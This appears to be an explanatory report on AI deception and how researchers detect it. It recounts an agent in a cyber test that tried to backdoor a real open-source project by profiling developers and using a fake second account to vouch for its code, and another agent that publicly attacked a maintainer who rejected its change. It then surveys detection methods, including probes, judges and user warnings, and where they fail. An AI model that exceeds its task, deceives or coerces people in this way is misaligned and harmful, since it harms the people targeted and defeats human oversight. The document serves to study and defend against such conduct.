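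In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the agent wrongly believed this would give it access to the simulated network. To get the code in, it needed the approval of a maintainer, who decides what goes into the software.

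The agent therefore began by studying two developers. It confirmed that one of their email addresses worked and used records of past contributions to estimate when its target would be online. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that it also signed a bug report in Danish to seem more convincing to a Danish-speaking maintainer. Much of this information was public, so an agent may not need access to a person's mailbox to tailor its approach to them.

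It then submitted the malicious code together with a working fix for a real bug. Like the three good delivery reports, the fix was genuine but gave a misleading impression of the whole.

Another GitHub user, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned that the code was malicious. The agent denied it, then submitted a new version of the harmful code, claiming to have corrected an accidental mistake. It used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it thanked the second for its independent verification. The maintainer still refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

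Observation and deception are both well documented here, but the agent doesn't seem to have offered the maintainer a deal. Unlike a refund offer, its false endorsement gave the maintainer no new incentive. It made the code look as though an independent person had already checked it.

We can't tell whether this would have worked on a maintainer who hadn't heard Demir's warning. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The discussion was also public, so a stranger could object, whereas the office manager reads the assistant's message in private.

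### What the tests say about frequency

AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. The agent had a technical task and chose to influence people as a way to complete it, whereas in most of the persuasion experiments the researchers gave the model a side to argue for. The setting was unusual, but one such case is enough to show that an agent can choose to influence people without a prompt that asks it to.

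However, the conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and its instructions didn't rule out social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help). In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its task. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, since agents acted similarly in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

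AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). The Hacker News cautions against treating the results as a comparison, because AISI has not established that it tested both models under the same conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's line of activity, so we can learn little from them about how often an office assistant would deceive its users.

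### Whether the agent thought the people were real

An agent that believes a maintainer is fictional might not be trying to deceive a real person. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent decided in its recorded reasoning that GitHub was probably real, but it appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated this situation in simulations at AISI. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how they gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would do harm. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 often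 attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

These results make an honest misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, because clearer information should have helped if Mythos 5 had simply been confused about who was real. Its mistakes also favoured the attack, since it gave bad reasons for thinking that targets were simulated but never for thinking that they were real.

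Mythos 5 was right that the targets in these experiments were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. The original agent had also concluded that its targets were simulated, when they were real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. This seems sensible, because an assistant that could convince itself that a real manager was fictional would be no less dangerous to her.

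Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the original transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. This suggests that the attack wasn't a fluke once the agent had reached that point, but the replays don't measure how often a new run would reach it.

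Mythos 5's behaviour was clearly directed at a goal, whatever it believed about the maintainer. It gathered information about its target, changed its methods when someone objected, and invented a second person to support the first. Habit is a poor explanation for this sequence, though it could explain Grok's ticket numbers.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In an earlier case, from February 2026, an agent used open pressure. The agent, known as MJ Rathbun, ran on the open-source framework OpenClaw and submitted a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. After the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Anthropic describes the post as a personalised attack meant to coerce him into reversing his decision.

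This was the only incident in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study to score 8 out of 9. It is easier to verify than the Grok case because the agent's post was public and Shambaugh documented the episode on his blog. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also investigated the background and concluded that malicious prompting did not appear to be the cause.

Their conclusion relies partly on the agent's owner, who later released its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. The prompt did not explicitly ask for such behaviour. But a prompt can encourage an agent to be combative without mentioning blog posts, and an owner can give further instructions in later messages. The released prompt is therefore useful evidence that nobody planned the attack, but it doesn't prove that the agent acted without encouragement.

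The agent didn't pretend to agree with Shambaugh or hide that it wanted its code accepted. It used what it knew about him to make the pressure personal, as the models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments used the executive's affair. The executive could still keep his secret by complying, but the post about Shambaugh was already online, so giving in would have helped him only if the agent then withdrew it or stopped attacking him. Neither account reports that he accepted the code.

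Whether this was manipulation depends on the definition. Because the pressure was open, Susser and colleagues would probably call it attempted coercion, while Klenk would be more likely to call it manipulative. On either view, the post harmed its target by attacking him publicly, even though it didn't get the agent what it wanted.

### Deceptions that nobody reports

We know about these cases because somebody noticed. Grok's user confronted it, Demir recognised the malicious code, and the agent's attack on Shambaugh was public. People who never discover a deception can't report it, so reports can understate how well AI systems deceive people. Reports can also overstate how often deception occurs, because users may mistake an ordinary error for a scheme. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, since one affects estimates of skill and the other affects estimates of frequency.

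Selective disclosure is especially likely to go unreported. Anyone who looks up a false ticket number can see that it is false, but the manager may never learn that two reports were missing. So the lack of a clear case like hers among these incidents is very weak evidence that such cases are rare.

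## How researchers propose to detect it

To find deceptions that nobody reports, an investigator has to compare what an AI told someone with something that person couldn't see, such as what the AI did later, what it knew at the time, or what it would have written if the answer hadn't mattered to it. Researchers have also looked for signs of deception inside the model and tried warning people during the conversation. Some of these methods suit one case, the refund offer or the withheld reports, much better than the other.

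### Comparing promises with actions

The simplest way to check a promise is to record it and see whether the AI keeps it. Software could extract every commitment from the office assistant's messages, store it with a due date, and later check whether the money arrived. Suppose the log shows after a year that managers received 12 of 60 promised refunds, or 20%. Even a manager with money to spare needs at least a one-in-three chance of payment to accept a deal, so she should now refuse.

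None of this helps the first manager, who signs today in exchange for a refund due next month. The log would also miss an insincere promise that someone keeps, as Leona did. Software can also misidentify commitments, as it often did in the Diplomacy games with CICERO.

A plan recorded before the message is more useful, because an investigator can compare the two on the same day, as Shi and colleagues did in their ten-round games. An operator could also require a scheduled task for every promise. The software would hold back the refund offer until the assistant had entered a date for filing the claim and shown that it could access the purchasing system. This would also stop offers that a model makes out of habit, with no plan to carry them out. The assistant could still delete the task after the manager signed, but the deletion would leave a record. Free-form notes are weaker evidence than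 a task list, because a model's written reasoning may omit or misdescribe what produced its output.

### Comparing statements with knowledge

The assistant's message about the supplier contains three accurate reports but leaves out two reports of late deliveries. Someone who reads only the message will see nothing wrong with it. A judge, either a person or another language model, who can also see which files the assistant opened will find the two missing reports. The judge needs this record to tell whether the assistant withheld the reports or never read them.

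The judge also needs a standard for which omissions count, because an assistant that has read months of mail leaves almost all of it out of any message, usually for good reason. One workable standard is to count an omission if the missing facts would change the decision of someone who relied on the message. The two missing reports meet this standard, since the manager in the earlier calculation would not have renewed after reading them.

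Judges that see only the text can miss some kinds of deception. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined how language models explained their judgments of whether texts were deceptive. The models relied heavily on factual plausibility and tended to treat accuracy as a sign of honesty, so they would probably fail to flag a misleading message made up of true statements. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar limit in results from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by language models. A model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it couldn't detect lies that depended on what the lying model knew.

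Often a model's knowledge comes from its training, so there are no files to inspect. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) try to infer that knowledge from the model's answers. They gave 16 models invented facts about who can contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Longer chains make the questions harder. One score measures how often a model gets a hard question wrong but answers a simpler, related one correctly in the same conversation. A second score compares equally hard questions whose correct answers are "yes" and "no". If a model is right 90 per cent of the time when the answer is "yes" but 45 per cent when it is "no", its answers are biased towards "yes".

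Wu and colleagues treat high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception. Random guessing should raise only the first score, and a consistent false belief should raise only the second. For most of the models, both scores rose as the questions became harder. But when a question is too hard, a model could fall back on a shortcut, such as assuming that long chains are complete. It could then score high on both by being wrong in a consistent direction without knowing the right answer.

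In a simpler example from the same paper, a model says that Intel developed the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD when the user says they are loyal to AMD. The operator could run a similar test in the office by asking the assistant, in a separate session with no renewal score, whether the supplier delivers on time. If the assistant mentions the late deliveries in that session but not to the manager, it had the information and left it out.

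### Comparing the message with what the AI would otherwise have written

Researchers can make this kind of comparison precise with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions, and diamonds for what each party is trying to achieve. Dotted arrows show what a decision-maker can observe. In the office example, a dotted arrow runs from the assistant's message to the manager's decision, and a solid one runs from her decision to the renewal score.

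Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors used a version of these diagrams for several agents to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One agent deceives another about a claim if all of these conditions hold:

- It intentionally causes the other agent's decision.
- The other agent has a false belief about the claim.
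- It does not believe the claim itself.

Belief and intention are both defined here by how an agent behaves. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome explains its choice, meaning it would have been willing to choose differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

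In one example, a defender is strong nine times out of ten. A strong defender prefers to hold its position and a weak one prefers to retreat. The attacker sees only whether the defender holds or retreats, and wants to attack only weak defenders. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for doing what it prefers. If the attacker attacks only those who retreat, a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for holding, so it bluffs. The attacker still does best by not attacking defenders who hold, because most of them are strong.

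If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat, because it would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for holding. It bluffs only to prevent the attack, which makes the bluff intentional.

The same reasoning applies to the refund offer. The manager signs because she expects a refund, and she wouldn't sign if she knew none was coming. The assistant schedules no claim, so it doesn't act as though it believes in the refund. An investigator would still need to check whether the assistant would make the offer if the renewal were certain. They could copy the assistant's files, add a note that the manager has already signed, and have the assistant write its message again many times. If the assistant promises a refund in 40 of 100 messages with the original files but in only 2 of 100 with the note, it is making the offer to get the renewal.

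The definition also covers the withheld reports, because it doesn't require a false statement. The claim here might be that no delivery came late. If the assistant sends all five reports when the manager has already signed but only three when she hasn't, it chose those three to affect her decision.

But the definition has an odd consequence if the manager would have renewed even after reading all five reports. Because the late deliveries make no difference to her decision, she doesn't count as believing that every delivery was on time, even if she would say so. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), another formal account, defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly installs a false belief, and measures the effect on the victim's behaviour as a separate step. This better fits a manager whom the assistant misled without changing her decision.

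A change in the message doesn't prove deception, since an honest assistant may also argue harder while the decision is still open. A deceptive assistant may also send the same message in both cases. If an operator has trained a model on renewals, that training may lead it to keep offering refunds even when the offer makes no difference. The model may also recognise the altered files as a test.

Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to prevent deception in two small games. In one method, they trained the agent as though its choice couldn't affect the other agent's decision, which amounts to deleting an arrow from the diagram. This stopped the bluffing in the first game. But in the second, the agent could earn points only by advising another player which of three numbers to bet on, so it learned nothing when trained this way. Training an assistant like this would remove its reason to warn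 the manager about late deliveries as well as its reason to invent a refund.

They instead checked each new strategy for deception and rejected any that were deceptive. The agent then learned to give honest advice. However, this check goes through every possible situation, which is feasible in a tiny game but not in an office.

Experiments with a randomised control group, such as Google DeepMind's, also compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but for people's decisions. If 60 of 100 managers renew after reading the assistant's message and 40 of 100 renew without it, the message caused about 20 renewals. An accurate account of a good supplier might have caused just as many, so the number doesn't show that the influence was wrongful. Adding a group that reads all five reports, including the two the assistant left out, would help. If only 30 of 100 managers in that group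 renew, the omission accounts for about 30 renewals. This still wouldn't show whether the assistant had a duty to give the managers those two reports.

### Looking for deception inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs of deception. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers choose the weights that best separate the activations from examples they have labelled honest from those they have labelled deceptive.

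A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts that researchers found a direction separating true statements from false ones, then disagreed about whether it holds across topics and types of sentence. Negation is one difficulty, because a probe can confuse it with lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the example of two false sentences, "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue", which produce similar activations although only the second contains a negation.

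Researchers often train deception probes on pairs of examples in which a model produces the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under an instruction to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors built a well-known probe from pairs like these in 2025. A probe trained this way may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found evidence of this, as its probes could still distinguish the two instructions when the model's response stated no answer and so couldn't be a lie.

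The labels can also be wrong, because models don't always lie when told to. In one dataset in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), they didn't lie in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the model. When the researchers instructed a model to deceive and asked it which mammal builds a lodge, it gave the right answer by praising the complexity of the beaver's lodges.

Later tests of probes have had mixed results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applied eight linear probes, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors, to models playing characters who contradict the facts. It reports failures under role-play and reliance on spurious cues. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the baseline probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, a probe that is nearly perfect on data like its training examples can do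 worse than chance on other data.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable. It reports that probes caught deception that models didn't put into words. In one test, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the answer was always the same. They then gave the model a hint that led it to switch answers, and asked whether it would have answered the same way without outside help. They applied the probe to this last exchange. The labels come from the model's own earlier answers, so they are more reliable than labels based on an instruction to lie. But a probe might still be detecting the hint rather than deception.

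Misleading true statements are harder to detect. Every sentence in the three good reports is true, so a probe for falsehood should find nothing wrong. A probe would have to detect the withholding itself, and there is some evidence that this is possible. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLMs Lie?* that a linear boundary can separate lies by omission from outright false statements in a model's activations. But they worked mainly with one small Llama model and used prompts to induce the lies, so their result may not carry over to an assistant that leaves out reports because of its score.

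*AgentDecept* (2026) tested separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation in agents that use tools. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, meaning a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98 per cent of the time. A detector combining the three kinds of deception scored 0.943, but most of the deceptive examples involved falsification, so this score is weak evidence that the detector can find concealment. The activations came from a second model that reprocessed transcripts of Gemini agents, so the probes had no access to Gemini's internals.

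The refund promise poses a different problem for a truth probe, because the promise is not yet true or false. The probe would have to detect that the model has no plan to keep it, which is harder than checking for a scheduled task.

### Manipulative language and changes of mind

A detector that reliably recognised manipulative language might still miss the conversations that change people's minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

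The researchers then had GPT-4o score all the conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and harmful persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, none clearly different from zero. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a correlation of 0.137 and so explains roughly 2 per cent of the variation (0.137 squared).

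Shen and colleagues stress that the prompts may still be good at recognising manipulative language, as their developers intended. But a company couldn't use these scores to find out which managers its assistant had influenced. Google DeepMind's studies suggest the same, since the frequency of manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict influence.

In a second test, four language models predicted each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores clearly helped only one model.

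The comparison with the detection prompts isn't quite fair, because the predicting models knew the initial rating. Someone who starts at 95 can hardly move up, whatever the chatbot writes. The predictions were also poor for individuals. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average in either direction, so predicting no change for everybody would have been only slightly less accurate than GPT-4o, which was wrong by 14.3 points on average.

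### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Detecting manipulation helps people only if someone acts on it before they decide. Two recent experiments tested warning people during a conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human experiences, slipped in a topic they hadn't raised, or gave harmful advice. A separate language model monitored the conversation, and in two of the five groups an animated dog barked when this model detected manipulation.

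| Group (30 people each) | Steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
| Warning during the conversation, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the conversation, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect compared with no warning. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects. The two kinds of live warning also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply makes a warning less effective.

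The dismissible warning worked even though few people reported noticing any manipulation. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 120 of the 150 flagged none of the scripted ones. Neither flagging nor awareness afterwards differed significantly between the groups. Noticing a tactic didn't guarantee that people resisted it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience most often, 14 per cent of the time, yet they followed 73 per cent of the suggestions that came with them.

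One of the scripted choices resembles the selective delivery reports. The chatbot described one hotel warmly and at length but gave the other, which was cheaper and better rated, a single plain sentence. Half of the participants who got no warning chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got the dismissible warning. Participants could look up both hotels' ratings through links, whereas the manager would first have to find out that two reports are missing.

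When Poonsiriwong and colleagues selected the monitoring model, it agreed with the script on 92 per cent of turns, but during the experiment it agreed on about 80 per cent. In the group with dismissible warnings, it raised about nine alarms per person on the ten manipulative turns and about four false alarms on the 18 others. The compliance figures cover only the manipulative turns, so they don't show whether the false alarms put people off good suggestions.

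Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested more detailed warnings on 488 people, all of whom asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. About half used an ordinary chat window. After the third reply, the others saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, with labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic. They could open a labelled reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

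Participants without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale, while those with warnings moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. The warned group also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.30 in the other group. Still, about 40 per cent of the warned group's messages showed no resistance to the chatbot, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives.

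These warnings were unusually accurate because the chatbot had to plan its tactic and hidden aim before each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried a detector that reads only the conversation, but its agreement with two human annotators was only 0.010 to 0.106 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.352 to 0.486. The experiment is therefore good evidence for warnings based on an AI's recorded plans, but not for warnings based on its messages alone.

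The experiment also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People who learn that a chatbot may be manipulating them might discount good advice just as much. Some participants may also have reported a smaller change because they guessed the purpose of the study. A more specific warning would partly solve the problem of people discounting good advice. If the manager's screen showed that the assistant had opened five delivery reports and attached three, she could ask for the other two without distrusting everything else it wrote.

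### When manipulation is rare

In both experiments, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. If manipulation is rare in an ordinary office, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of honest ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

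The table shows how this share changes with each of the assumptions.

| Manipulative conversations | Share of them caught | Honest conversations flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 1% | 91% |

When manipulation is rare, catching more of it barely raises the share of alarms that are correct, while reducing false alarms raises it a great deal. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can miss most of the deception. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it allowed them on 1 per cent.

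Those false alarm rates are per turn, so they add up over a long conversation. If errors on different turns were independent, a rate of 1 per cent per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18 per cent of honest 20-turn conversations. But errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the figure.

A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the operator runs every flagged conversation through another detector that has the same error rates as the one in the first example but errs independently. It would flag 81 of the 90 manipulative conversations that the first detector caught, along with about 10 honest ones, so 89 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two language models that read the same transcript are unlikely to err independently, since both may judge a manipulative conversation honest because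 its statements are accurate. A check of which files the assistant opened, or which tasks it scheduled, uses different evidence, so it is less likely to repeat the first detector's mistakes.
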